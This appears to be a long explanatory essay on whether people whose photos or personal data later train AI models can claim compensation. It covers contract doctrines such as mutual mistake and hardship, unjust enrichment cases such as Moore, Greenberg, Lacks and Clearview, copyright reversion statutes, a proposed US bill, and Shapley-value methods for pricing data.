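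The bank was also better placed than the photo site to foresee what might happen. Everyone knows that exchange rates move, and a bank can estimate by how much. The photo site had no comparable record from which to predict which technologies people would invent. Ana's best reply is that the site did not need to foresee a particular technology. A company that reserves the right to develop "new" services knows that some unforeseen use may prove valuable, and the licence gave the site the whole benefit of that possibility with no time limit. *Andriciuc* is therefore more useful against open-ended wording than against the AI deal itself.

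### A diamond and a cow

Ana might instead argue that she and the site both misunderstood what her pictures were. A mutual mistake is a false belief about a basic fact that both parties share when they make a contract, and it can allow one of them to undo the deal. Two American cases from the 1880s show how hard it is to say which mistakes count.

Clarissa Wood owned a small yellowish stone that someone had told her was a topaz. She showed it to a Milwaukee jeweller, Samuel Boynton, who said it might be one and offered her a dollar. She refused, but in December 1883 she needed money and went back and accepted. The stone turned out to be an uncut diamond worth about $700. She offered Boynton $1.10, the price plus interest, and asked for the stone back.

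The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Wood in *Wood v. Boynton* (1885). Justice Taylor found no fraud, because Boynton had never seen an uncut diamond and did not suspect that this stone was one. Both could have investigated further, and Boynton had bought the same stone Wood showed him. Taylor added that if Boynton had instead paid $500 for a stone that Wood honestly believed to be a diamond, he could not have demanded his money back when it proved to be a topaz. Taylor left open whether Wood might have had a better chance in a suit in equity, a more flexible branch of the law.

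Two years later, Michigan's Supreme Court helped a seller in a similar position. Hiram Walker agreed to sell a cow called Rose to a banker, Theodore Sherwood, for $80. According to *Cows and Contracts*, Walker believed she could not breed, but George Graham found she was pregnant when he weighed her before delivery. Whitney puts her true value at $750 to $800. Walker refused to hand her over, and Sherwood sued. In *Sherwood v. Walker* (1887), Justice Morse accepted that a seller could refuse to deliver in these circumstances.

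The headnote to *Theodore C. Sherwood v. Hiram Walker et al* distinguishes between a thing that differs "in substance" from what the parties intended to sell and one that differs only in quality. On that test, the results in the diamond and cow cases look reversed, because a diamond and a topaz are different substances, whereas a pregnant cow and a barren one are not. In 1982 Michigan's Supreme Court itself called the reasoning in the cow case "inexact and confusing" and limited the decision to its facts.

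The two results make more sense if one asks who took the risk. Under the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, a party bears the risk of a mistake if the agreement assigns that risk to him, or if he knows that his knowledge is limited but "treats his limited knowledge as sufficient". Wood was unsure what the stone was and sold it anyway, whereas Walker thought he knew that Rose was barren. Page similarly explains in *The Law Of Contracts* that someone who knows she lacks exact knowledge of a fact cannot plead mistake when the fact turns out differently from what she hoped.

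The 1982 case shows how an agreement can allocate the risk. A couple bought an apartment building and then discovered that its sewage system was so inadequate that nobody could lawfully live there. Both sides had been mistaken, but the buyers had agreed to take the property in its present condition, so they bore the loss.

### A mistaken fact or a failed prediction

A mistake, in this sense, concerns the facts at the time the parties made their contract, not a wrong forecast. Wood's stone was already a diamond in 1883, and Rose was already pregnant before Graham weighed her. If Wood had sold a real topaz, and topazes had become fashionable ten years later, she could not have claimed mistake.

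Ana could argue that her pictures resemble the diamond. The patterns of light and colour that an AI model can learn from were the same in 2012 as in 2025, but nobody had recognised that they were useful.

This argument is too broad, because it would also treat someone as mistaken if she sold a field before a railway station was planned beside it. She knew where the field was but failed to predict the railway. Holiday pictures became valuable to AI developers because researchers invented new kinds of models, computers became powerful enough to train them, and companies began to pay for data, all after Ana joined the site. Most users never considered the matter, so they did not even make a wrong prediction.

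Courts can sometimes treat a failed prediction as a mistake about an existing fact. In 1967 the aluminium company Alcoa agreed to process metal for Essex, a wire manufacturer, at a price that rose with a general price index. Electricity became far more expensive in the 1970s, and Alcoa expected to lose more than $75 million. In *Aluminum Company of America v. Essex Group* (1980), a federal court in Pennsylvania changed the price. It reasoned that the index's suitability for tracking Alcoa's costs was already a fact in 1967, and that the parties had been mistaken about it.

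Ana could similarly argue that both sides wrongly believed in 2012 that the licence suited the ordinary business of a photo site. But few courts have followed the Alcoa decision, and it helped a company that was losing large sums by keeping its promise, whereas Ana loses no money when the site licenses her pictures.

Early recordings of speech are closer to the diamond. Someone who called Google's directory in 2007 and thought her voice had no value for training was mistaken about an existing fact. Google did not share the mistake, so it was not mutual. American courts can also undo a contract when only one side was mistaken, especially if the other side had reason to know of the mistake. But the caller would have to show that she held some belief about the value of her voice and that this belief was basic to the call, which could be difficult if she called only to find a restaurant.

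Even if the value of Ana's pictures was a fact, she might have taken the risk of being wrong about it. Wood wondered about her stone and even asked a jeweller, whereas Ana never thought about AI training, so she was hardly conscious of not knowing what her pictures were worth for it. But she agreed that the site could use them to develop new services, and any user who reads those words can see that she does not know what the services will be. A court could find that the licence itself put the risk on Ana. A court that enforced only the meaning both sides shared could not find this unless Ana had understood the licence that way, which is doubtful if she never read it.

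The more clearly a licence covers unknown uses, the harder it is for Ana to claim mistake or changed circumstances, because it is harder to say that she did not accept the risk of those uses. But such wording also helps her claim unconscionability, since she can argue that the company should never have asked her to accept that risk.

Ana would also have to show that the mistake seriously unbalanced the exchange. Walker had agreed to sell a cow for about a tenth of its value, and Wood sold a diamond for less than a five-hundredth of its value. Ana gave up pictures that earned the site $0.60 and received years of free storage. If a court undid the contract, each side would normally have to return what it had received, so she might end up owing the site money.

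### Hardship after the contract

Some legal systems also allow courts to adjust a contract because of later events. Under section 313 of the German Civil Code, a party can ask a court to adapt a contract if the circumstances on which it was based have seriously changed. The party must show that, had the parties foreseen the change, they would have agreed on different terms or not agreed at all. The party must also show that it could not reasonably be expected to keep to the unaltered contract, given how the contract or the law distributes the risk.

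This looks promising for Ana because it does not depend on how the exchange looked in 2012. But if both sides had foreseen AI training, she would probably still have joined, and the most likely difference is that the licence would have mentioned it.

For a long time, French law was much stricter. In the *Canal de Craponne* case of 1876, the owner of an irrigation canal wanted to raise charges that dated from the sixteenth century and no longer came close to covering its costs. France's highest civil court refused, because judges could not replace terms the parties had accepted. Since October 2016, article 1195 of the Civil Code has let a party ask to renegotiate if an unforeseeable change makes performance excessively costly and that party did not accept the risk. If the talks fail, a judge can eventually revise or end the contract. The article applies only to contracts made after it came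 into force, so it would not help someone who joined a French photo site in 2012.

The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, define hardship most precisely. An event must fundamentally alter the balance of the contract, either by making a party's performance more expensive or by reducing the value of what she receives. She must also have been unable to take the event into account or control it, and must not have assumed the risk. The Principles are for businesses, so they could apply to a professional photographer who had chosen them but not to Ana.

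An unexpected gain for one side fits neither of the changes that the Principles describe. Suppose a baker agrees to supply a café with bread at a fixed price for ten years. She may suffer hardship if the price of flour rises twentyfold. If instead the café becomes famous and sells its sandwiches for twenty times as much, she may feel that she deserves more, but her bread costs no more to bake. Ana's case is like the second one. She does not have to do anything when the site licenses her pictures, and the storage she receives is worth as much to her as before.

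Ana gives up little by letting the site use her pictures, even though they have become more valuable, because she can still license them to anyone who wants them. At most, she has lost the chance to make the developer pay her instead of the site, and a developer is unlikely to negotiate with one person for a few holiday pictures. The rise in value would matter more if she had given the site exclusive rights, just as the baker would lose other sales if she had promised the café her whole output.

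A professional illustrator has a better claim to hardship. If she loses customers to a model trained on her pictures, the developer's windfall comes with a real loss to her. She would still have to show that the licence caused the loss. If the developer could have trained an equally good model on other people's pictures, she would have lost the same customers even without the licence.

An older rule lets a seller cancel a sale based on the price alone, without proving that the buyer behaved badly or that circumstances have changed. Roman law, in a ruling attributed to the emperor Diocletian, allowed someone who had sold land for less than half its just price to cancel the sale unless the buyer paid the difference. Medieval lawyers extended the rule to other contracts. Austria still has a general version of it, and France lets a person who sells a building for less than five-twelfths of its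 value cancel within two years.

Both countries measure the value at the time of the sale, so a photograph with no market price in 2012 would not qualify. Using 2025 prices would not help Ana much either. Thirteen years of storage would probably have cost her more than $0.60, so she still received more than half the value of what she gave. Her complaint is about the size of the site's gain, and general contract law seldom requires a party to share a windfall. Some copyright laws, however, let creators claim more when their work earns far more than anyone expected.

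## Compensation claims after the value appears

Under general contract law, Ana has little chance of sharing in the $60 million that her photo site received. Other areas of law sometimes let people claim part of a gain that arose long after they handed something over. *Retroactive compensation* is payment for data that a company has already collected or used. People who sue for it usually claim unjust enrichment, while some copyright statutes let people reopen the original agreement.

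### Unjust enrichment

*Unjust enrichment* means holding a benefit at another's expense without a legal ground for keeping it. If a bank pays $500 into the wrong account, the account holder must return it, even though he did nothing wrong and promised nothing. The claim suits people like Ana because a court can base the award on what the other side gained. Damages for breach of contract normally depend on what the claimant lost, and Ana would struggle to prove any loss.

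In *Greenberg v. Miami Children's Hospital Research Institute, Inc.* (2003), the Southern District of Florida listed the elements of unjust enrichment under Florida law. The claimant must have given the defendant a benefit that the defendant knew about, the defendant must have accepted and kept it, and keeping it without paying must be unfair in the circumstances. Ana could easily show that the site accepted and kept her pictures, so the dispute would be about fairness.

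A valid contract on the same subject usually blocks a claim for unjust enrichment. In *MONY Life Insurance Co. v. Perez*, an insurer won a jury verdict for unjust enrichment against a man who had claimed disability benefits. An appeals court set the verdict aside because the insurance contract already covered the subject, according to Carlton Fields' *Eleventh Circuit Vacates Jury Award in Favor of Insurer*. A contract is itself a legal ground for keeping a benefit. If courts ignored it, a judge could change the price of any deal that turned out better for one side than the other.

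Ana's claim therefore depends heavily on what her licence covers. If it permitted the sale to the AI developer, the site has a legal ground for keeping the money. If it did not, her claim is stronger, but some courts would still tell her to sue for breach of the licence instead, because it governs the use of her pictures even when the site goes beyond its terms.

People who have no contract with a company may still be able to sue it for unjust enrichment. Visitors to the websites of the music company UMG alleged that it collected their data after they had declined cookies. The court rejected their claim for breach of an implied contract because UMG let people use the sites whether or not they accepted cookies, so there had been no bargain. But it allowed their unjust enrichment claim to proceed. Data Privacy and Security Insider notes that UMG may have to give up the value it got from the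 data.

In the United States, federal copyright law can also override state-law claims that protect much the same rights as copyright. In December 2025 a New York judge held that it overrode a claim of unjust enrichment over the training of language models. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, describes this as confirming earlier rulings. A federal judge in California disagreed in Reddit's case against the AI developer Anthropic, finding that each of Reddit's claims, including unjust enrichment, involved something beyond copyright (Crowell & Moring, *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted*). Reddit's users, who wrote the posts without pay, are not claimants in that case.

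### Moore's spleen

Courts faced similar claims over human tissue decades earlier. John Moore went to the UCLA Medical Center in October 1976 with leukaemia, and his doctor, David Golde, advised him to have his spleen removed. According to Moore's complaint, Golde arranged before the operation to take parts of the spleen for research. He had Moore travel from Seattle until 1983 to give more samples, including blood, skin and bone marrow. When Moore asked whether the samples had commercial value, the defendants said no. Golde had by then used Moore's white blood cells to start a *cell line*, a population of cells that keeps reproducing in the laboratory, and the university patented it in 1984. A biotechnology company gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000 over three years.

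In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California assumed that these allegations were true and asked whether they gave Moore a claim. It held that a doctor must disclose any research or financial interest that might affect his medical judgement. Moore could therefore sue over the operation and the later visits, but not over the blood tests on his first day, because he had not alleged that the defendants already knew his own cells might be valuable and meant to exploit them.

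The court thus treated what the doctor knew when he took each sample as decisive, much as Millum and Bromwich do in their account of consent. The photo site in 2012 was in a position similar to Golde's on that first day. When Google launched its telephone directory, its position was closer to Golde's before the operation, but a caller asking for a restaurant does not rely on Google's judgement as a patient relies on a doctor's.

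Moore also claimed that he still owned his cells, so using them without permission was *conversion*, the wrongful use of another's property. The court rejected this claim. Conversion requires no fault, so every researcher who later received the cells would have been liable, even one with no reason to suspect a problem. The judges feared that each sample would become a ticket in a "litigation lottery". They thought that the duty to disclose protected patients well enough and that the legislature should decide on any wider liability.

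The court added that the patented cell line was distinct from the cells in Moore's body, because researchers had needed skill to create it. The cell line was useful for making lymphokines, which regulate the immune system and have the same structure in everyone. An AI developer could similarly argue that its engineers built the model, and that what the model learned about beaches from Ana's pictures is not specific to her beach.

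### The Canavan families

The claimants in *Greenberg* had helped researchers find the gene for Canavan disease, a fatal inherited disorder that occurs most often in Ashkenazi Jewish families. In 1987 Daniel Greenberg, the father of affected children, asked the researcher Reuben Matalon to look for the gene. Greenberg and a charity found other families, who supplied blood, urine, autopsy samples and money, and they built a confidential register of patients. Matalon's team isolated the gene in 1993. His hospital then patented it without telling the families, and in 1998 began restricting testing for the gene and charging royalties.

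The Southern District of Florida dismissed every claim except unjust enrichment. It held that the families no longer owned what they had donated, and that a researcher who was not their doctor had no duty to disclose his financial plans. But it refused to treat the families as mere donors, because they had invested time and resources in a "continuing research collaboration". The hospital argued that it had also taken risks and that the families had got the test they wanted. The judge replied that the families, too, had invested without any guarantee of success. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the hospital owed anything.

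Most people who upload pictures look more like donors than collaborators. Ana used the photo site for her own purposes and did nothing to help it develop AI. The volunteers who moderate Reddit's forums have a better case because they have spent years removing spam and abuse from an archive that Reddit now licenses. The terms they accepted would still be an obstacle.

### Henrietta Lacks's estate

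In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from the tumour of Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman with cervical cancer, without her knowledge. She died that year at 31. Her cells became the first human cells to reproduce indefinitely in a laboratory, and researchers used these HeLa cells in work on the polio vaccine and gene mapping. Taking samples without permission was not illegal at the time, according to pharmaphorum's *Judge says Ultragenyx must face Henrietta Lacks estate suit*. Johns Hopkins says it never sold or profited from the cells, but companies did make money from them.

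Lacks's estate began suing such companies in 2021, seventy years after the biopsy. Ultragenyx, a gene therapy developer, replied that the family had sued the wrong defendant and had waited too long. It said that Johns Hopkins had given the cells away worldwide, and that Ultragenyx had never sold a consumer product made from them. In *Lacks v. Ultragenyx Pharmaceutical, Inc.* (2024), a federal judge in Maryland let the unjust enrichment claim proceed, but she described her finding that the company's liability was plausible if the allegations were true as a "modest conclusion".

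| Company | Position in the estate's suits |
|---|---|
| Thermo Fisher Scientific | Settled in August 2023 |
| Novartis | Settled in February 2026 |
| Viatris | Settled later in 2026 |
| Ultragenyx | Still defending the case |

The table is based on the account of the family's lawyers, Seeger Weiss. *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks' estate over use of her cancer cells* (Witte, 2026) reports that the estate had demanded all of Novartis's net profits from the cells. Because all of the settlements are confidential, the amount it received is not public. The settlements show that companies will sometimes pay to end such a case, but they do not establish that the law required payment or provide an amount that other claimants could use.

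Like personal data, Lacks's cells seemed worthless to their source and became valuable through other people's work, often after many transfers. But Lacks agreed to nothing, so the companies had no contract with her to rely on. Her position resembles that of Ana's sister, who appears in the photographs but never had an account, or of someone whose résumé a scraper copied. Ana's own position is different because she clicked "I agree" and received years of storage.

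HeLa cells were also hard to replace, because other samples died soon after leaving the body. A developer can usually find another beach picture to use instead of Ana's, which makes it much harder to trace a particular share of the gain to her, even if a court agrees that the company should pay something.

### A stake in Clearview AI

A group of people whose pictures Clearview AI had scraped came close to receiving part of the company. Clearview sells a search engine for faces. It copied photographs from public websites and analysed them so that customers could identify a stranger from a single picture. After a newspaper investigation in January 2020, people across the United States sued the company.

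The people whose pictures Clearview collected had no contract with the company, but the Seventh Circuit still called their claim of unjust enrichment "speculative" in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026), partly because the pictures were already public. Illinois residents had a better claim under the state's biometric privacy law, which entitles a person to $1,000 if the company was careless and $5,000 if it broke the law recklessly or on purpose.

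Clearview could not pay sums like that to everyone. The mediator, a retired judge, said it could not meet a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. The parties therefore agreed on a payment tied to the company's future. *Injury Equity* (Schaack, 2025) calls this a "future stakes settlement" and describes it as a way to recover something from companies that have too little cash. An independent settlement master would have managed the claim, which could pay out in several ways.

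| Event | Payment to the class |
|---|---|
| Clearview lists its shares, merges or is sold | The value of a 23% stake as of September 2023, diluted by new investment as the founders' shares are |
| The settlement master sells the stake | A commercially reasonable price |
| The settlement master demands cash by 30 September 2027 | 17% of Clearview's revenue since final approval in March 2025 |

Each Illinois resident would have received ten shares of the payment, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. The class valued Clearview at about $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth $51.75 million. Lawyers' fees would have taken 39.1% of that, according to Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*, leaving about $31.5 million.

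Two members of the class appealed, objecting that the stake might never pay anything and that Clearview would keep using people's faces. A coalition of states supported them and asked for at least a nationwide way to opt out, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025). The objectors also quoted Schaack's criticism that such deals turn "victims into shareholders", who gain when the business that wronged them grows.

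The Seventh Circuit thought these objections insufficient because winning at trial might have bankrupted Clearview and left the class with nothing, and the claims that could have stopped the business were weak. But on 13 July 2026 the court set aside the approval of the settlement because nobody had negotiated solely for the people who would get one share. All eight original class representatives had refused to support the deal, and their four replacements all lived in states whose residents would receive more. The court accepted that unequal shares might be fair but could not tell whether ten to one was the right ratio. The parties do not appear to have announced a new settlement since.

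The objection about shareholders is much stronger for some complaints than for others. Someone who never agreed to facial recognition may reasonably refuse to profit from it, but someone who accepts the use and only wants a share of the gain has no reason to want the business to fail. Giving her a stake also avoids having to guess today what the data will eventually be worth. If Ana's photo site had promised its users in 2012 a small percentage of any future licensing income, they could have shared in the AI deal without anyone having to foresee it.

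Cash settlements are hard to distribute when a class is very large. In August 2026 a divided appeals court approved a deal in which Google will pay $62 million over its use of location data, as Law360 reported in *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts*. The money goes to lawyers and outside organisations, and users receive nothing because the court agreed that paying them all individually was "infeasible".

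### Old copyright licences and new media

Unforeseeable value has come up more in copyright law, because authors often sell their rights before anyone knows what a work will earn or what devices will play it.

In 1939 the composer Igor Stravinsky let Disney use *The Rite of Spring* in the film *Fantasia* for $6,000. Disney released the film on video in 1991 and took in more than $360 million. The licence allowed Disney to record the music "in any manner, medium or form" for use in a motion picture. In *Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney* (1998), a federal appeals court in New York held that this wording covered video. The court reasoned that a party who wants an exception to broad wording should negotiate one.

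The Ninth Circuit favoured the creator in *Cohen v. Paramount* (1988). A 1969 licence allowed a film company to use a song in a film and show it in cinemas and on television, and reserved all other rights to the song's owner. The court held that the licence did not cover videocassettes. The parties did not know of home video, so they could not have bargained over it, and the court saw no reason for the licence holder to take the whole windfall. Courts in New York later refused to stop a publisher of electronic books from selling novels whose authors had given Random House the right to publish them "in book form".

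The wording explains much of the difference. Ana's permission to "operate and improve the service" is closer to "in book form", while Google's 2012 licence is closer to Stravinsky's. American courts now face the same question about AI. The legal database company Fastcase is suing Alexi, which licensed Fastcase's data for "internal research purposes" and used it in AI that writes legal memos. The law firm Proskauer points out in *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) that the licence is older than the general awareness of generative AI.

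Interpreting the licence usually leaves the creator with either no further payment, if it covers the new use, or the right to refuse permission altogether, if it does not. Statutes can instead let the use continue and require a payment.

### Statutes that reopen the bargain

German copyright law has separate rules for unforeseen uses and unforeseen success. From 1966 to 2007, an author could not license a type of use that was still unknown. Since 2008 she can, but only in writing. Once the licensed company sends notice of the planned new use to her last known address, she normally has three months to withdraw permission. If the use goes ahead, she has a right to separate, fair payment for it and cannot waive that right in advance.

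Under the rule on success, an author can demand a further share if her pay turns out to be disproportionately low compared with what the work earned. This applies even to a familiar use, whether or not anyone could have foreseen the earnings. She can also claim from a company that later acquired the rights. Jost Vacano, chief cameraman of the 1981 film *Das Boot*, received 204,000 marks for his work and then spent more than a decade in court seeking a share of the film's later earnings.

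Article 20 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive made a version of this second rule general. Authors and performers can claim additional pay when the original amount turns out to be disproportionately low compared with all later revenue from the work. Companies cannot contract out of the rule, and a separate article requires them to report to creators at least once a year on what their works earn. Without those reports, few creators would know they had a claim.

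American law instead lets authors usually terminate licences they granted from 1978 onwards after 35 years, whatever the contract says, if they give at least two years' notice. The right does not cover works that employees made for their employers. A congressional committee justified it in 1976 on the grounds that authors have a weak bargaining position, partly because no one can know a work's value before it has been exploited.

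Ana took her own pictures, so she could end her 2012 licence in 2047, which is probably far too late to matter. The statute also lets the licensee keep using *derivative works* (new works based on the old one) that it made before the termination. If a court counted an AI model as a derivative work, the developer could keep the model it had already trained but would need new permission to train another on her pictures.

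The German rule on unknown uses would help her more. If a court counted AI training as a type of use unknown in 2012, her click would probably not meet the rule's requirement of a written contract. The rules on disproportionate pay fit her case badly, because her free storage was probably worth more than her pictures earned.

### What a rule for personal data would need

Copyright protects people who create things, so most of these rules do not cover search histories, location records or a face in someone else's picture. A legislature could write a similar rule for personal data, but it would first have to choose what triggers a payment. A new kind of use is a better trigger than disproportionately low pay, because users of free services were never paid an amount to compare with the company's gain.

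The rule would have to apply whatever the terms of service said, or companies would add a waiver. It would also have to require companies to report when they use people's data to train a model, because Ana cannot tell from a model's output whether her pictures helped to train it, whereas Stravinsky's publisher could see *Fantasia* in the shops. The rule would have to cover the developer as well as the site, as German law does for later owners of rights, because the developer may make the larger profit.

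It is also usually harder to work out who should be compensated for personal data than for copyrighted work. A song usually has a few known authors, while a group photograph is personal data about everyone in it. If only account holders could claim, Ana would be paid for pictures of her sister, who would get nothing. To include everyone who appears, the site would have to identify them, perhaps with face recognition, which many of them would object to.

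### The American proposal

The *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (S.2367), which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2025, would make anyone who uses a person's data without "express, prior consent" liable to that person. Training generative AI would count as a use. The claimant could recover her actual damages, three times the profits from using her data, or $1,000, whichever is greatest, and a court could add punitive damages.

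The consent would have to be specific. A company could not require it as a condition of a service unless the service reasonably needed the data. The company would also have to name each outside recipient in a notice separate from its terms of service. Terms that force users into arbitration or ban class actions would not apply to these claims, which would remove one of Ana's main obstacles.

For most people the $1,000 minimum would matter far more than the share of profits. Three times Ana's $0.60 is $1.80. If all 100 million users of her site claimed the minimum, the total would be $100 billion, more than 1,600 times what the developer paid. That liability would be a strong reason to ask first, but its size is unrelated to a fair division of the gain. A company that obtained proper consent without paying for it would owe nothing, however much it later earned. The bill therefore answers the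 scope objection but does little about the sharing objection.

The bill is also far from becoming law. The Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and the bill tracker wtfvote.us still showed no later action in June 2026. Even if Congress passed it, it might not cover past training, because it has no clause that applies it to earlier conduct and American courts presume that new liabilities apply only to future conduct. A company that trained its next model on Ana's old pictures after the law took effect would find it harder to argue that the law didn't apply.

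### Old claims and settled expectations

The law normally gives people a limited time to sue, because evidence disappears and defendants need to know when a matter is closed. Maryland allows three years for claims like the Lacks estate's. The estate has been able to pursue Ultragenyx because of an exception that few other claimants can expect to benefit from. Maryland denies the time-limit defence to outside companies that do business there without registering, as McKay (2024) explains in *Henrietta Lacks' Family Still Seeks Justice For 'Immortal' Cells*. Ultragenyx argued that this exception was unconstitutional. In March 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case and said that proof that the company did business in Maryland would defeat its time-limit defence, according to Varona (2025) in *Ultragenyx Loses Bid To Toss Suit Over Henrietta Lacks' Cells*.

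For data, much depends on when the time limit for claims starts to run. Ana's site gained nothing from AI until 2025, so it would be odd if her time to claim that gain had run out by 2015. The people who called Google's directory in 2007 are in a weaker position, because Google was using such recordings to improve its speech models within a few years. Starting the time limit when a company discloses the new use would be fairer to users, who cannot sue over a use they have no way of discovering. It would also encourage companies to disclose early.

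Reliance is a more serious objection when the defendant did not collect the data itself. A university laboratory that trains a small model on a public dataset resembles the innocent researchers whom the court in *Moore* wanted to protect. A large developer that buys an archive of old family pictures is different, because it can ask how the seller obtained its rights. Restitution law already takes account of this by generally protecting buyers who paid without notice of anyone else's claim.

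An order to delete a model can destroy years of work, but a company that must hand over part of an unexpected profit keeps the rest. A claim on profit is less reassuring for developers with large revenues and no profits. Clearview agreed to set aside a share of its revenue, which is easier to measure than profit, but a company pays such a share even in years when it makes a loss.

The objection from legal certainty is strongest against retroactive changes. Companies that know in advance they may have to share a windfall can account for it in their offers, though they may then pay everyone less at the start. They cannot do this for a contract they signed in 2012. Claimants also depend on legal certainty. Illinois amended its biometric privacy law in 2024 to allow each person only one recovery instead of one for every scan. In April 2026, the Seventh Circuit applied this limit to cases already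 pending when the law changed, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

In 2008, Germany lifted its ban on licensing works for uses that were not yet known, and it also changed old copyright contracts. Publishers and broadcasters held archives full of works that they could not put online without finding every author. Under the new law, those who already held all the main rights to a work also received the rights to new uses, unless the author objected in time. In return, they had to pay for the new uses through *collecting societies*, which gather royalties on behalf of many authors.

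A legislature could offer photo sites a similar exchange. They would get a clear right to license their old archives if they notified users, let them refuse, and paid a share to those who didn't refuse. That would largely meet the sharing objection, and companies might welcome it because their current rights over pictures from 2012 are so uncertain. It would do less for people who object to the training itself, because many of them would never see the notice and the law would again treat their silence as agreement.

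## What one person's data is worth

If photo sites had to share what old archives earn with their users, someone would have to decide how much each user gets. An equal split of the AI deal gives Ana $0.60. By other measures, her data is worth a fraction of a cent or nothing, and by one, a talkative forum member's posts are worth a few hundred dollars. A measure that suits one complaint may be useless for another.

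### Value at sign-up

Suppose that in 2012 the photo site had a one-in-a-thousand chance of one day licensing its archive for $60 million. The expected value, or payoff times probability, was $60,000, which is $0.0006 for each of the site's 100 million users. That figure is a little high, because money that arrives in thirteen years is worth less than money today.

On this measure the site did not underpay Ana, who got years of storage in return. Comparing the storage with the $60 million instead would leave out the sites that never made such a sale. If a thousand similar sites opened in 2012 and only one made such a sale, the other 999 also stored their users' pictures but earned nothing from AI. In the same way, someone who sells a lottery ticket at a fair price before the draw has made a fair bargain, even if the ticket wins.

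The odds here are invented, and nobody in 2012 could have supplied real ones. A licence as open as Google's also let the company benefit from every other use anyone might think of. If there had been a hundred possible deals like this one, each with the same odds and price, the licence would have been worth $0.06 a user. Users therefore have reason to ask more for an open-ended licence than for a single use, though the amount each would get is still tiny.

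Suppose instead that only the site knew the odds, and its private research showed an even chance of the sale. Ana's share was then worth $0.30, or 500 times its value at the longer odds. The storage was probably still worth more to her, so her better complaint is that the site did not tell her the odds. Across all its users, the site had concealed an expected gain of $30 million. If rival sites had known, they might have competed for users by offering more storage or a share of the proceeds.

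For the sharing objection, Ana needs a different measure, one of what her data contributed to the gain that arrived in 2025.

### Marginal, average and Shapley value

The *marginal value* of a person's data is how much value a dataset would lose without it. The *average value* is the value of the dataset divided by the number of contributors. The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised, is the value a person's data adds when they join, averaged over every order in which the contributors could have joined.

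Suppose three people's data is worth $90 if at least two of them contribute, and nothing otherwise. If one person leaves, the other two still have $90, so each person's marginal value to the full set is $0. The average value per person is $30. The Shapley value is the average of what a person adds across every order in which the three could join. In each order, the first person adds nothing, the second raises the value from $0 to $90, and the third adds nothing. Each person comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of a third of $90, or $30.

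The average and the Shapley value are equal here because the three people are interchangeable. Suppose instead that one of them has a rare disease and the data is worth $90 only if it includes hers and at least one other person's.

| Case | Marginal value | Average value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two are enough: each person | $0 | $30 | $30 |
| The patient is indispensable: the patient | $90 | $30 | $60 |
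| The patient is indispensable: each of the others | $0 | $30 | $15 |

A developer that negotiates with one person at a time has no reason to pay more than the marginal value of that person's data, because that is all it loses if the person refuses. For Ana, one of 100 million users, that value is close to zero. A court would arrive at the same figure if it asked how much worse off the developer would be without her data. Every other user's data also has a marginal value close to zero, so a developer that paid only marginal values could buy the whole archive for almost nothing.

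Marginal value can also come out too high. Bax (2019), in *Computing a Data Dividend*, gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle that is worth something only when complete. If each helper were paid the value she added when she joined in, whoever placed the last piece would get everything, and people would start hiding pieces. Paying for each piece according to what the finished puzzle would lose without it would be no better, because the payments for a 1,000-piece puzzle would total 1,000 times what the puzzle is worth. The Shapley value of each piece is a thousandth of the puzzle's worth.

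Shapley values add up to the value of the whole. Two people have equal values if their data makes the same difference to every possible group, and a person whose data never makes a difference has a value of zero. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) treat these last two properties as conditions of fairness and add a third, that a person's values for separate tasks should sum to her value for all of them. They show that only the Shapley formula and its constant multiples meet all three conditions.

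The usefulness of a person's data does not determine what that person deserves. Ghorbani and Zou used UK Biobank data from 22 health centres to train a model that predicts colon cancer, and the Nottingham centre's data had a clearly negative value. They suspect this is because age, the best predictor elsewhere, did not separate sick patients from healthy ones there. That does not mean Nottingham's patients owe anyone money. In the example above, the patient with the rare disease gets four times as much as the others because she is ill, and it is debatable whether she deserves it. The values also depend on the task, the training method and everyone else's data, so the same pictures could be worth something to one model and nothing to another.

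### The cost of calculating a Shapley value

For *n* contributors, the Shapley value of person *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all contributors, *S* is any group that leaves out person *i*, |*S*| is the number of people in that group, and *v*(*S*) is the value of its data alone. The square brackets contain what person *i* adds to the group. The fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly that group comes before her. When any two of three people are enough, she adds $90 to each of the two one-member groups and nothing to the others. Each of those two groups has a weight of 1/6, so the formula again gives $30.

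A developer has to train a model without certain people's data to find out what it would be worth without them, and *Local Shapley* (2026) treats this training as the main computational burden. The calculation covers every possible group of contributors, so each extra person doubles the number of groups. Three people form eight groups, counting the empty one, and thirty people form more than a billion. For Ana's site, the number of groups has about 30 million digits. A developer that spends tens of millions of dollars training one model will not train even one more to work out her share.

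Researchers therefore estimate the values from samples. Ghorbani and Zou draw joining orders at random and stop working through each one when further data hardly changes the result. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses 64 random orders and stand-in models that need less computation. Bax shows that exact values are practical to compute for some simple methods, such as predicting from the most similar past examples. But for large language models, the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) still describes the computation required as an obstacle to real use. The shortcuts it lists include using a language model to estimate the values.

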